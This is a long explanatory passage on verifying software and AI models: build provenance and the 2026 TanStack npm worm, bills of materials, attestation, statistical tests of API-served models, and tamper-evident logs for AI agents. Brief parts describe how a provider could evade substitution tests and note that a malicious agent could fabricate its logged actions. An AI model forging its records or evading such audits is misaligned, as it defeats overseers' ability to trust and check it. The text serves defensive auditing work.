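A *provenance statement* is a signed record of how a file was built and from what source. For a software package, it might name the source repository, the exact code version and the build pipeline. The SLSA specification defines four levels of protection that a build service can give this record and the build itself. SLSA (2026) explains the difference between the upper two.

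| Build level | What it requires | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | The user has no record to check |
| 1 | A provenance statement | Someone may be able to forge the statement |
| 2 | A hosted build service that signs the statement | Malicious code in one build may affect another or misuse the signing identity |
| 3 | Builds that can't affect one another or reach the signing keys | The service may faithfully build malicious source code |

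Level 2 already stops some attacks. For example, a stranger who publishes an imitation of an internal package can't produce a statement that names the company's real repository. But this protection works only if the user's installer compares the name in the statement with the expected name.

### The worm of May 2026

TanStack is a collection of free JavaScript packages for building websites. On 11 May 2026, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages in about six minutes, all with valid provenance. TanStack's *Postmortem* explains how the attacker got TanStack's real release pipeline to generate that provenance.

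Anyone can propose a change to a public project on GitHub. TanStack had an automated job that ran each proposal's code inside TanStack's own project to measure how the change would affect the size of its software. The programmer who set up the job had recognised the danger and given it read-only permissions, but those permissions didn't cover the *cache*, where the pipeline keeps downloaded packages for reuse.

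The attacker's proposal put altered packages into the cache. Two minutes after the job saved them, the attacker removed all the changes from the proposal and closed it. A maintainer who looked at the proposal later would have seen nothing unusual, but the altered packages were still in the cache.

Nearly eight hours later, a maintainer accepted an unrelated bug fix, which started the release pipeline. The pipeline ran the altered packages from the cache. The pipeline had permission to request a short-lived publishing token from npm, and the malware copied this token from the machine's memory and published the malicious versions itself. The pipeline's own publishing step never ran, because the malware had made the tests fail. The same thing happened in a second release run a few minutes later.

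Malicious code ran inside TanStack's publishing workflow and used the workflow's identity. TanStack says that nobody stole an npm token and that the workflow "was not compromised", apparently meaning only that nobody took a long-lived token or changed the workflow's instructions.

The packages stole cloud, GitHub and other credentials from anyone who installed them. According to OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), the malware also spread through the victim's own packages, as the Tensorlake worm later did. The malware reached more than 170 packages. Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, was one of the companies hit on 11 May. Its outside investigators found no evidence that the attackers had tampered with the code it delivers to customers.

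TanStack learned of the attack from an outside researcher. It gives the delay as about 20 minutes, but its timeline puts the report at roughly 19:50 UTC, 24 to 30 minutes after the two batches appeared. TanStack admits that it was lucky, because an attacker who had not broken the tests could have gone unnoticed for hours longer. TanStack couldn't withdraw most of the bad versions itself, because npm doesn't allow this once other packages depend on them.

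### Was the provenance really level 3?

Many reports said the malicious packages had level 3 provenance. Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages* attributes this claim to the security company StepSecurity. SLSA says the claim is wrong because npm's built-in provenance reaches only level 2.

The SLSA project has an interest in defending its top level, but anyone can check the correction against the specification. Level 3 forbids one build from putting false entries into a cache that another build uses, which is what TanStack's attacker did. The blog Engineer in Tokyo also notes that GitHub's provenance statements reach level 2 by default.

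A level 3 build service would have blocked the route through the cache. It would not have fixed the job that ran strangers' code inside TanStack's project, and the attacker might have found another way to exploit that job. Level 3 also requires trust in whoever runs the build service. On GitHub, a project can reach level 3 by using a shared workflow, but whoever controls that workflow could affect every project that uses it.

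### What provenance would have revealed

The same campaign hit Mistral, a French AI company whose packages connect applications to its models. Mistral (2026) reports that an infected developer's device was involved. The malicious npm versions failed because they tried to run a file that wasn't there. But the malicious Python version, 2.4.6, stole credentials on Linux as soon as a program loaded the package, and it was available for about three hours.

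Provenance would have been more useful here than in TanStack's case. GitLab's *Malicious dropper in mistralai 2.4.6 PyPI package* (2026) notes that Mistral's repository contained no version 2.4.6 and no record of a release run for it. The malicious LiteLLM release of October falls between the two cases:

| Malicious release | What the records showed | What would have exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral's Python package | No source code or pipeline run for this version | Requiring a statement from Mistral's pipeline |
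| LiteLLM 1.107.0 | The real pipeline, but the wrong source repository | Comparing the repository with the expected one |
| TanStack's packages | The real pipeline and the right repository | Noticing that the release run had failed |

SLSA says that ordinary verification tools don't check whether a release run succeeded. A project can set up an alert for packages that appear during a failed run, but a more careful attacker would keep the tests working.

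A stronger check is to rebuild the package from the official source code on separate machines and compare the result with the published file. This works if the build is *reproducible*, meaning that the same source always produces the same bytes. TanStack's source code was clean, so a rebuild without the altered cache would have produced files that differed from the published ones. A rebuild wouldn't reveal malicious code in the source itself, because both builds would contain it.

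Attackers have continued to publish malware with valid provenance. Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports ten such versions of one npm package in August. Mascellino's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (2026) reports another case in September. The insurer should therefore reject packages that lack the provenance it expects, but still apply the waiting period to packages that have it.

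### Bills of materials

A *bill of materials* is a list of a system's parts. The two main formats for software are SPDX and CycloneDX. CycloneDX added support for machine-learning models in 2023, and SPDX added profiles for AI and datasets in 2024. A list for the insurer's chatbot could include the version of vLLM, every package vLLM requires, the model's hash, the base model and any known training datasets.

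Such a list is most useful after an incident. On 21 October, the insurer could have searched its lists for LiteLLM 1.107.0 instead of inspecting every machine. The search would miss any copy installed after the list was made, so the insurer should generate a new list with each build and compare it with the software installed on the machines.

A bill of materials can also be incomplete. If a model's developer doesn't disclose the training data, the insurer can't fill in that entry. Signing the list protects it against later changes but doesn't make it complete. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that AI bills of materials describe single items and don't connect them across organisations, which makes it hard to find everything derived from a bad dataset or model.

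### Why models are harder to trace than programs

An independent rebuild can't verify most models, because a second training run would normally produce different weights even if the insurer had the developer's data, code and thousands of GPUs.

One cause is rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the other 4 again gives 1,000. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and adding 1,000 gives 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. GPUs keep more digits, but they also round, and the order in which they add numbers can vary from run to run. The resulting differences grow over millions of training steps.

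A different hash after retraining is therefore no evidence of tampering. Cesarano and Monperrus give the example of an attacker who takes over a training cluster and plants a backdoor in the model. The model would come with a valid provenance statement, and nobody could disprove that statement by repeating the training.

A model may also have several sources. A developer can merge the weights of several models, or train a small model to imitate a larger one, in which case the small model depends on both the larger model and the dataset used for the imitation. A program's build files usually list its components, so software tools can trace them, but model developers often record a model's sources incompletely or keep them secret for commercial or legal reasons.

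In 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory found more than a thousand images of child sexual abuse in the image dataset LAION-5B and recommended withdrawing models trained on it where feasible. But no system linked the dataset to the models that developers had built from it, so nobody could automatically produce a list of them.

Some steps in a model's history are repeatable. Converting a file to another format usually gives the same result each time, and quantizing can too if the software and settings are fixed. Cesarano and Monperrus suggest checking these steps by hash and relying on signed records only for the training. If one of the insurer's engineers converts a pickle file to safetensors, a second engineer can repeat the conversion on another machine and compare the hashes. Matching hashes show that nobody changed the weights during the conversion, though they don't reveal how the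 original developer trained the model.

### Checking the running machine

All the checks so far concern files. An administrator could verify the correct model and then load a different one. *Remote attestation* helps with this by providing a hardware-signed statement of what software a machine has loaded. It works roughly as follows:

1. As the protected part of the machine starts, the processor calculates hashes of its initial software.
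2. The insurer's checking program sends the machine a new random number.
3. The processor signs the hashes and the random number with a key that its manufacturer has certified.
4. The checking program verifies the signature and certificate, and compares the hashes with an approved list.
5. If everything matches, it sends the machine a secret, such as the key for decrypting the weights.

The random number prevents an attacker from reusing an old statement. Sending the decryption key last prevents a machine with unapproved software from reading the weights.

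The hashes usually cover the software that starts first, not the hundreds of gigabytes of weights that the server loads later, so the approved software has to check the weights. If its start-up program loads only a model with a particular hash, a machine running that program should be running that model. The insurer also has to ensure that the program can't switch models afterwards without a new check.

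An attestation describes the software at the time of measurement. If an attacker later gets in through a flaw in vLLM, the hashes of the initial software will still match.

### Confidential computing

Attestation is part of *confidential computing*, which also protects a program's memory from the owner of the machine. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP do this for *virtual machines*, software-defined computers that share one physical machine. NVIDIA's H100 brought similar protection to GPUs, and the processor and GPU encrypt the data they exchange. If the insurer rents its machines, confidential computing can keep the cloud company's administrators from reading prompts or copying weights.

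The insurer still has to trust the makers of the processor and GPU, who control the keys and the low-level software. It also has to trust the people who wrote the programs inside the protected area, who could have made mistakes or included a way for data to get out. And it has to trust its own staff who maintain the list of approved hashes, because anyone who can edit that list can approve a malicious version.

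Confidential computing can protect large models with little slowdown. Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, measured a slowdown of less than 7% for most language-model queries, and close to zero for larger models and longer texts. Larger models slowed less because most of the delay came from moving data between the processor and the GPU, and they do more computing for each byte moved. The result covers one generation of GPUs, so the insurer should measure its own workload, especially if it splits a model across many GPUs.

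Hardware attestation is less mature for training. Cesarano and Monperrus describe it as promising but not yet available at the scale of the largest training runs.

### The physical attacks of 2025

In autumn 2025, researchers published Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, three attacks on confidential computing. In each, the attacker puts a small device between a memory module and its socket. The device can observe or redirect data travelling between the processor and memory.

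These systems encrypt data, but the same data at the same address always produce the same encrypted bytes. An attacker can therefore recognise when a value repeats, and can sometimes restore an old value without the processor detecting the change.

| Attack | Memory type | Reported cost of equipment | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | About $50 | Bypassed protections from Intel and AMD |
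| WireTap | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Extracted an attestation key from Intel's older SGX system |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Extracted attestation keys from newer systems, including Intel's TDX |

The stolen attestation keys do the most damage, because an attacker who has one can sign a statement that a machine is running approved software when it isn't. The checking program accepts the statement because the signature comes from a genuine key. TEE.fail also showed that this undermines NVIDIA's protection for GPUs, which depends on a trustworthy processor. A customer could believe that a model was running in a protected environment while the operator read every prompt.

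These attacks require someone to open the machine and, typically, to control its ordinary software too. Intel and AMD say their products aren't designed to stop such physical attacks. That limit is reasonable if the insurer rents machines in a large cloud company's guarded data centre and mainly fears outsiders or remote administrators, but it is a serious problem if the insurer doesn't trust the company that owns the building.

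A key stolen from one machine can also affect customers elsewhere, because an attestation doesn't normally show where the processor is. The insurer can reduce this risk by accepting attestations only from processors that its cloud company has registered at a known site, but it then has to trust that register.

### Testing the model behind an API

For harder questions, the insurer's chatbot uses an outside provider, which normally offers only an *API*, an interface for sending prompts and getting answers, so the insurer can't hash the provider's files. The provider might use a quantized copy to save money, or replace the model with a newer one, without telling customers. Cesarano and Monperrus mention a study in which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% over three months. Customers had no way to return to the earlier version.

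Comparing a single answer with the expected one doesn't help much, because models usually choose their words partly at random. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, instead compare many answers. They assume that the tester can get answers from a trusted copy of the model, for example by running its published weights. Let P be the distribution of the trusted copy's answers to a set of prompts, and Q the distribution of the API's answers. The test decides between two hypotheses:

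- H₀: P = Q, so the API behaves like the trusted copy.
- H₁: P ≠ Q, so something is different.

The researchers' best general-purpose test measures how similar two answers to the same prompt are by counting the positions at which their text matches. Call this similarity k. If x and x′ are two answers from the trusted copy, and y and y′ are two from the API, the difference between the distributions is

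D = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y).

The first two terms measure the similarity among each model's own answers, and the last measures the similarity between the two models' answers. If P and Q are the same, D is zero.

Suppose, for example, that the prompt allows only the answers "yes" and "no", and that k is 1 if two answers match and 0 otherwise. The trusted copy returns "yes" 80% of the time, and the API returns it 50% of the time.

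- Two answers from the trusted copy match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68.
- Two answers from the API match with probability 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50.
- One answer from each matches with probability 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.50.

So D = 0.68 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.18.

With a limited number of answers, D will rarely be exactly zero, even for an honest provider. The tester can estimate how large D would be by chance by pooling the answers, splitting them at random into two groups and recalculating D. After repeating this many times, the tester rejects H₀ if the original D is larger than, say, 95% of the random ones.

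Gao and colleagues tried the test on models that they had quantized, fine-tuned or *watermarked* (made to choose words in a hidden statistical pattern). With an average of 10 answers per prompt, the test had a median *power* of 77.4%, meaning that it detected a typical change about three times out of four. With 20 prompts, the tester would need only 200 answers from the API.

They then tested 31 commercial endpoints that offered four of Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. If all 31 had matched the weights and the test had a 5% false-alarm rate, one or two would have failed by chance, so most of the eleven differences were probably real. They don't prove that anyone cheated, because a different chat template or a mistake in the settings can also change the answers. The cause may not matter to the insurer at first, because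 its earlier tests no longer apply.

### How a provider could evade the test

A dishonest provider could send only some requests to the cheaper model. If it sends a share s of them, D falls to s² times what it would be if every request went there. In the example above, replacing the model for 10% of requests would reduce D from 0.18 to 0.0018. The random variation in D is roughly inversely proportional to the number of answers, so the tester would need about 100 times as many answers, or about a thousand per prompt instead of ten.

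The provider could also recognise the test, since few customers send the same prompt ten times, and answer those prompts with the genuine model. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) examined tactics like these in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* and found that tests based only on text often fail against subtle or adaptive substitution. Tests are stronger if the API also returns the probabilities the model assigned to its words, but many providers don't offer this.

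A later method makes the test harder to recognise. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu et al., 2025) compares each API answer with several answers from a trusted copy of the model. The tester sends each prompt to the API only once, so the prompts can look like a customer's normal traffic. The insurer could use questions like those its claims handlers ask, with the personal details removed.

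None of these tests is likely to find a backdoor. They also require a trusted copy of the model, which customers don't have if the weights are secret. In that case, the insurer can save the API's answers from the week it tested the chatbot and compare new answers with them. If the answers differ, the insurer should repeat its tests, even if the provider had good reasons for the change.

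## How can a log be made to reveal tampering?

When the insurer's server verifies a model's signature or a claims handler asks a question, a program records the event in a log. A *tamper-evident log* lets people detect later changes to its entries but may not prevent them. A *tamper-resistant log* is hard to change or delete, for example because another system holds it. An investigator wants both properties, because detecting a deletion doesn't restore the entry.

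Suppose an intruder uses a stolen password to copy the insurer's personnel database at 2:14 a.m., and the tool server logs this as entry 500. At 2:30, after the server has logged entry 600, the intruder takes it over and wants to remove entry 500. If the log is an ordinary text file, the intruder can delete the line without leaving any trace of it in the file.

### Linking each entry to the one before

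In a *hash chain*, the server stores a hash with each entry. It calculates the hash from the entry and the previous entry's hash:

h_i = H(h_(i−1), entry_i)

Here H is the hash function and h_0 is a fixed starting value. If the intruder changes entry 500, h_500 no longer matches it. Correcting h_500 makes h_501 wrong, because the server calculated h_501 from the old h_500, and the same problem repeats for every later hash in the log. Deleting or reordering entries also breaks the chain.

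But the calculation uses no secret, so the intruder can change entry 500 and recalculate every hash after it to produce a valid chain. This takes an ordinary computer less than a second, even for a full day's log of 50,000 entries.

The chain becomes useful once someone the intruder can't reach has a copy of a later hash. Suppose the server sends its latest hash to an auditor every midnight. That 32-byte hash covers every entry so far, so if the intruder rewrites entry 500 the next day, the recomputed hash won't match the auditor's copy. At 2:30, however, the auditor has only the previous midnight's hash, which doesn't cover entry 500.

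### Keys that the server erases

The server could protect recent entries by attaching a code that it calculates with a secret key, as NVIDIA did for messages between its server's processes. Someone who edits the log without the key can't produce the right codes. But the server needs the key to write entries, so an intruder who takes over the server can use the key to forge the whole log.

The solution is to keep replacing the key and erasing the old one. This gives the log *forward security*, which means that stealing the current key doesn't help anyone forge earlier entries. Bellare and Yee (2001), in a paper whose first version dates from 1998, applied the idea to access logs. Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, developed a version that needs little computing. They set out the steps in an earlier paper, *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs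 on Untrusted Machines*. In simplified form:

1. Before the log starts, the server shares a secret key, A_0, with a trusted machine somewhere else.
2. For entry j, the server calculates the chain hash and then uses the current key, A_j, to calculate a code for that hash.
3. It calculates the next key, A_(j+1) = H(A_j).
4. It permanently erases A_j.

Nobody can run a good hash function backwards, so an intruder who arrives after entry 600 finds A_601 but can't work out A_600 or any earlier key. The trusted machine kept A_0, so it can calculate every key and check every code. Since each chain hash depends on all the entries before it, one correct code is enough to verify every entry up to that point.

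Schneier and Kelsey also encrypt each entry with a key that depends on A_j and on the type of entry. The trusted machine can then give an auditor the keys for only one type, such as login entries. The auditor can read those entries but can't read other types or alter anything.

This method still has gaps. A backup of the server's memory may contain a key that the server has since erased. An intruder who takes control between the server writing an entry and replacing the key can forge that entry, which may be the one that records the break-in. With a gateway such as LiteLLM, which writes its log after answering, the intruder's code might be running before any entry about the attack exists. An administrator who could read the server's memory from the start may have copied an early key, so the method protects much better against later break-ins than against insiders.

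Anyone who holds A_0 can also forge the log. This is acceptable when the insurer is checking its own server, but it wouldn't satisfy a customer in a dispute with the insurer.

### Cutting off the end

An intruder who can't forge old entries may still be able to hide an attack by deleting them. Suppose the intruder removes entries 500 to 600. The server can't convincingly continue the log after entry 499, because the next entry would require A_500, which no longer exists. But if the intruder then switches the machine off, the log ends correctly at entry 499 and looks like the log of a machine that crashed.

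Schneier and Kelsey have the server write a special last entry whenever it closes a log normally. A log without one is suspicious, but the cause could be a crash rather than an attack. It helps more if the server regularly reports its number of entries and latest hash to another machine. If it reported 540 entries at 2:20, a log of 499 entries is incomplete. Schneier and Kelsey let the system's designer choose how often the server reports, and it should report more often if the designer expects more frequent break-ins.

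### Checking one entry among a billion

A long hash chain is slow to check. An investigator who has the latest hash and wants to confirm that entry 500 is in the log needs data for every later entry. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, estimate that this might take 800 megabytes for a randomly chosen entry in a log of 80 million. Their own design needed 3 kilobytes.

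The design is based on a *Merkle tree*, which combines hashes in pairs. Suppose a log has eight entries with the hashes n1 to n8:

| Level | Hashes |
|---|---|
| Entries | n1, n2, n3, n4, n5, n6, n7, n8 |
| Pairs | n12 = H(n1, n2), n34 = H(n3, n4), n56 = H(n5, n6), n78 = H(n7, n8) |
| Fours | n1234 = H(n12, n34), n5678 = H(n56, n78) |
| Root | H(n1234, n5678) |

The log's operator signs and publishes the root, together with the number of entries, as a *tree head*. To show that entry 3 is in the log, the operator supplies an *inclusion proof* of three hashes: n4, n12 and n5678. The investigator then:

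1. Calculates n3 from the entry itself.
2. Combines n3 with n4 to get n34.
3. Combines n12 with n34 to get n1234.
4. Combines n1234 with n5678 to get the root, and compares it with the published one.

If anyone had altered entry 3, n3 would be different and so would the final result. The investigator doesn't need to see the other seven entries.

Each extra hash in the proof allows the log to be twice as long. Three hashes are enough for 2³ = 8 entries, and 30 are enough for 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion. At 32 bytes per hash, the proof for a log of a billion entries is at most 960 bytes. With a hash chain, the investigator would need about 500 million hashes on average, or 16 gigabytes.

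The best-known use of Merkle trees for logging is Certificate Transparency, the system of public logs of website certificates that Intruder searched to find AI servers. Sigstore's logs serve a similar purpose for software signatures. The technical specification, *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021), adds one byte before hashing an entry and a different byte before hashing a pair of hashes. Without this precaution, a forger could pass off a pair of hashes as an entry.

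An auditor also has to know that the operator has only added entries since the last visit. A *consistency proof* shows this. Suppose the auditor saved the root when the log had six entries, and it now has eight. The old root was H(n1234, n56). The operator supplies n1234, n56 and n78, and the auditor makes two calculations:

- H(n1234, n56) should equal the old root.
- H(n1234, H(n56, n78)) should equal the new root.

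If both match, the new log consists of the six old entries, unchanged and in the same order, plus two more. An operator who had altered entry 3 would have a different n1234, so no single value would work in both calculations. For a billion entries, a consistency proof contains at most 31 hashes.

Tamper-evident logging takes little computing power. Crosby and Wallach's prototype handled 1,750 events a second on one processor core, or 10,500 if another machine did the signing. Even at the slower rate, 50,000 entries would take less than half a minute. Their design also lets an operator delete old entries under an agreed rule and prove that it deleted no others.

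### Showing different readers different logs

The discussion so far has assumed that the log's operator is honest, at least until a break-in, but Crosby and Wallach assume that the operator may be dishonest from the start. Suppose the insurer's log administrator creates a *split view* by showing the security team one version of the log and an outside investigator another, which differs only in entry 500. Both versions have valid signatures, and the administrator can supply correct inclusion and consistency proofs for each. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol doesn't prevent this, so readers have to trust the log's operator unless they have some further protection.

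Two readers can discover a split view by comparing tree heads. A *witness* is an independent party that makes this comparison routine. It remembers the last tree head it saw, asks for a consistency proof whenever the operator publishes a new head, and signs that head only if the proof is correct. Under the specification *tlog cosignature*, readers can require signatures from a minimum number of witnesses, called a *quorum*, before they trust an inclusion proof. transparency.dev's *can i get a witness network* explains that witnesses working together keep all of a log's readers on the same version. Witnesses need only hashes, so the insurer doesn't have to show them its claims handlers' questions.

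If there are five witnesses and readers require signatures from three, any two groups of three signers share at least one witness. The administrator therefore has to corrupt at least one witness to get both versions of the log signed. In general, with n witnesses and a quorum of q, the administrator has to corrupt at least 2q − n of them. Requiring four signatures out of five raises the number from one to three, but readers can't accept a new tree head if two witnesses are offline. The calculation assumes that all readers use the same list of witnesses. If the security team and the investigator rely on entirely different witnesses, the administrator can show each a different version.

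Witnessing of this kind already works on a large scale. *Auditing Key Transparency* (Galicer, Meunier and Lewi) describes how Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, audits WhatsApp's log of its users' encryption keys. Cloudflare checks that each version of the log is unique and follows the previous one.

The insurer's own machines can also act as weak witnesses. Schneier and Kelsey suggest that each machine regularly record the other machines' latest hashes in its own log. To hide a change to one log, an intruder would then have to rewrite several others. This wouldn't stop an administrator who controls all the machines.

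But a log reveals tampering only if someone checks it. Crosby and Wallach point out that an operator who knows nobody will audit an entry can change it without being caught. They assume there is at least one auditor whom the operator can't corrupt.

### Preventing deletion

Schneier and Kelsey note that cryptography can't stop anyone from deleting a log. Preventing deletion requires *write-once storage*, which accepts new data but doesn't allow changes to old data. They give recordable CDs and paper printouts as examples, and mention that Cliff Stoll once attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose. Many modern products use software to block changes to old data on ordinary disks. These products stop someone who has taken over the tool server from altering or deleting the log, but may not stop someone with full control of the storage system or physical access to the disks.

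The insurer can also send each entry to a log server as soon as a program writes it. Schneier and Kelsey say their system of changing keys is unnecessary if the connection is fast and reliable, because the entries are already out of the intruder's reach. The tool server's credential should let it add entries to the log server but not change or delete them.

The log server should be run by people who don't run the systems it records, using separate credentials. In October's attack on LiteLLM, a log that the owner's stolen token could delete would have been as exposed as the repositories. If the attacker did delete the records of LiteLLM's automated jobs, as the company first said, a hash chain might have shown that records were missing, but investigators would have needed a copy stored elsewhere to learn what was in them.

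The insurer should use both a log server and an outside witness, because a log server doesn't protect against its own administrator and a witness can't restore a deleted entry. For example, the log server could build a Merkle tree and send a tree head to the witness every five minutes. That makes 288 tree heads a day, with about 9 kilobytes of hashes. The administrator could then secretly rewrite only the entries added since the last tree head.

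An intruder may also cut the connection so that new entries never reach the log server. If each machine sends a short numbered message every minute, even when it has nothing to log, the log server can raise an alert when the messages stop.

### What no log can prove

None of these methods shows that an entry was true when a program wrote it. Once the intruder controls the tool server, they can make it log whatever they want, such as recording the theft of everyone's salaries as a question about leave. The false entry would have a correct hash, a correct code and a valid inclusion proof. Witnesses who sign a tree head that covers the entry confirm only that nobody changed it afterwards.

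A log also can't show that a program recorded every event. If the entries are numbered, deleting one later leaves a gap in the sequence, but an event that was never logged leaves no gap because it never received a number.

The insurer can find some evidence of missing entries by comparing records from systems that an attacker is unlikely to control at the same time. Suppose the gateway's log shows 9,000 calls to the outside provider in a month, but the provider bills the company for 9,400. Either the gateway failed to log 400 calls or someone made them without going through the gateway, perhaps with a stolen key. The comparison doesn't show which happened, but it gives the insurer a specific discrepancy to investigate.

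### The 2026 proposals for AI agents

In 2026, several people proposed standard log formats for AI agents to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. These proposals, called Internet-Drafts, come from individuals or small groups and are not IETF standards. Anyone can submit a draft, and it expires after six months unless someone renews it. The drafts below differ greatly in how well they withstand the attacks described above.

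*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a hash chain for each of an agent's sessions. The chain uses no key, and signatures are still optional in the August 2026 version, so an intruder can rewrite an unsigned log and recalculate its hashes. Sharif recommends, but doesn't require, a closing record and an outside copy of a hash that covers the session. If the closing record is missing, a monitoring system is supposed to add a substitute that attributes the gap to a crash. The system might therefore blame a crash when an intruder has cut off the end of the log.

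The March version also has a weakness in how it handles privacy requests. When someone has a right to have a record deleted, the operator replaces it with a "tombstone" containing the old record's hash, and checking programs accept the break in the chain. But an intruder could replace an inconvenient record with a tombstone too. Even if the agent had signed the original, nobody could check the signature without the deleted text. A separate signature from the person who approved the deletion would help.

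In *AIVS*, Stone (2026) proposes a package that contains an agent's log and everything needed to check it. Each entry's hash covers seven fields, including the time, the tool's name and the cost, but not the tool's inputs, outputs or errors. An intruder could therefore change the record of whose salary an agent looked up without affecting any hash. Stone states that changing any field is detectable, but the draft's own hash formula contradicts this. Signing the log doesn't help, because the signature covers only the hashes.

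Signatures are optional in AIVS as well, and the package includes the public key and the checking program. A forger can sign a false log with a new key and supply a program that reports success. Stone acknowledges that the package doesn't establish whose key it contains, and that a malicious agent could invent actions and still produce a valid chain. Anyone checking the log should get the key and program from outside the package.

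1F916 Protocol Project's *The Agent Record* (2026) describes a much stronger design, in which the service that keeps the log signs a Merkle tree head every five minutes and outside witnesses check consistency before adding their own signatures. If every key used in a check came from the package itself, the checking program has to report the result as "unanchored", meaning only that the package is internally consistent. The service is also supposed to give a signed receipt when it accepts an event. If the event never appears in the log, the agent can publish the receipt as evidence.

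| Attack | *Agent Audit Trail* (March) | *AIVS* | *The Agent Record* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing one entry | Detectable, except for a false tombstone | Undetectable for inputs, outputs and errors | Detectable |
| Rewriting the whole log | Detectable with a session hash kept elsewhere, or with signatures if the intruder lacks the key | Detectable if the agent signed the log, the reader knows the real public key and the intruder lacks the private one | Detectable by comparison with earlier tree heads |
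| Cutting off the end | May look like a crash | Same conditions as for rewriting | Detectable, except for events since the last tree head |
| Showing a split view | No protection | No protection | Detectable if the reader relies on an honest witness |

The condition about witnesses in the last row matters because *The Agent Record* requires only one trusted witness's signature for its best verdict, "witnessed". A reader who relies on a single witness is protected only if that witness is honest, even if there are many others.

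The project's experience also shows that a sound design can have a faulty checking program. Within one day, two outside reviewers each found a case where the program trusted a key from the package it was checking. The project then found that the program would accept forged proofs for logs with more than about 4.3 billion entries, because it halved large numbers incorrectly. The project has published and fixed these faults, but nobody outside it has yet built a second checking program from the draft.

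Other drafts address particular weaknesses. In *AGTP-LOG* (2026), the platform that runs the log signs the entries, so an agent can't forge its own history. The platform could still forge it, and the draft leaves the rules for witnesses to a later version. *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) gives the log to an independent custodian and requires a complete sequence of entries. *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts* (Toraman, 2026) proposes signed receipts for what an agent "was recorded as doing", so a receipt doesn't guarantee that the record is true.

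There is little sign yet of agreement on one format. *Agent Action Receipts* (Sahu, 2026) compares its own proposal with at least five others, and *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes another, from Ericsson and Fraunhofer. The insurer doesn't need to wait for a standard, because a Merkle tree works with any log format. The company can keep its present format, send the entries to a separate log server and have an outside witness sign the tree heads.

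## What should an AI system's logs record, and who should be able to read or delete them?

A tamper-evident log can show that nobody has changed an entry, but the entry may still lack what an investigator needs. Suppose a claims handler at an insurer complains that a colleague learned the handler's salary from the chatbot. The insurer's investigator has to find out who asked, which model answered and with what settings, what text and documents the model received, which tools it called and what they returned, and who had recently changed the configuration.

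### A sample record

Several programs log parts of the same request, so the application should give each request a number and pass it along. The gateway, inference server and tool server can then put that number in their own entries. For an ordinary question about leave, the combined record might look like this:

| Field | Sample value | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Request number | 48213 | Which entries belong together? |
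| Time | 3 December 2026, 14:02:07 UTC | When did it happen? |
| Caller | Employee 204170, through the chat page, virtual key no. 12 | Who called? |
| Model | Hash of the model's manifest | Which model answered? |
| Settings | Configuration 31, including standing instructions and chat template | How was the model set up? |
| Input | Full prompt, with the name and version of each document in it | What text entered? |
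| Tool call | Leave balance of employee 204170; allowed; "11 days" | What did the tools do? |
| Output | The model's answer, and the answer after the guardrail | What did the handler see? |
| Configuration change | Number 31, made by one named administrator and approved by another on 1 December | Who changed the settings? |

The record should include the handler's identity because the application uses the same virtual key for everyone. LiteLLM describes a similar problem with agents that several business units share. The record should contain the key's number, never the key itself.

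A model's name isn't enough either, since a quantized copy may have the same name and the gateway may have fallen back to another model. When the insurer uses the outside provider, it can log only the model and version that the provider reports. Sharif's *Agent Audit Trail*, one of the proposed log formats for agents, makes the model's name optional, so a log in that format might not show which model was used.

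Refused requests are worth logging because fifty refused salary lookups in one evening, for example, suggest that someone was trying to get in. Sharif's format requires an outcome for every action, and "denied" is one of the choices. When a person approves an agent's action, the log should name them. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) quotes a requirement from OWASP, a software-security organisation, to record the approver, the time, the details of the action and the decision.

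Configuration changes are easy to overlook because they are often logged separately from prompts. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a common log for events from fine-tuning, deployment and monitoring. With such a log, if a chatbot began revealing salaries on a Tuesday, an investigator could see that someone had expanded its database tool's permissions on Monday night.

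### Why the answer itself has to be in the log

It might seem that the investigator could recover a missing answer by running the same prompt through the same model. This often fails because models normally choose their words partly at random. Suppose a rerun has a 98% chance at each step of choosing the same token as the original. For an answer of 200 tokens, the chance of getting the same text is

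0.98^200 ≈ 0.018, or less than 2%.

The insurer can turn off the random choice, or record the number that determines it, but this doesn't guarantee the same answer. Inference servers process several people's requests together, and the size of the group can affect how a GPU rounds its results. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a small rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and every later token is then based on different text.

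The personnel database may also have changed since the original request, and the outside provider may have withdrawn the model. Rerunning an agent can also do harm, for example by paying a claim twice. The log therefore has to contain the output and the tools' results. Reruns are still useful for measuring how often the model gives a bad answer, as long as the tools are disconnected.

### Credentials in the logs

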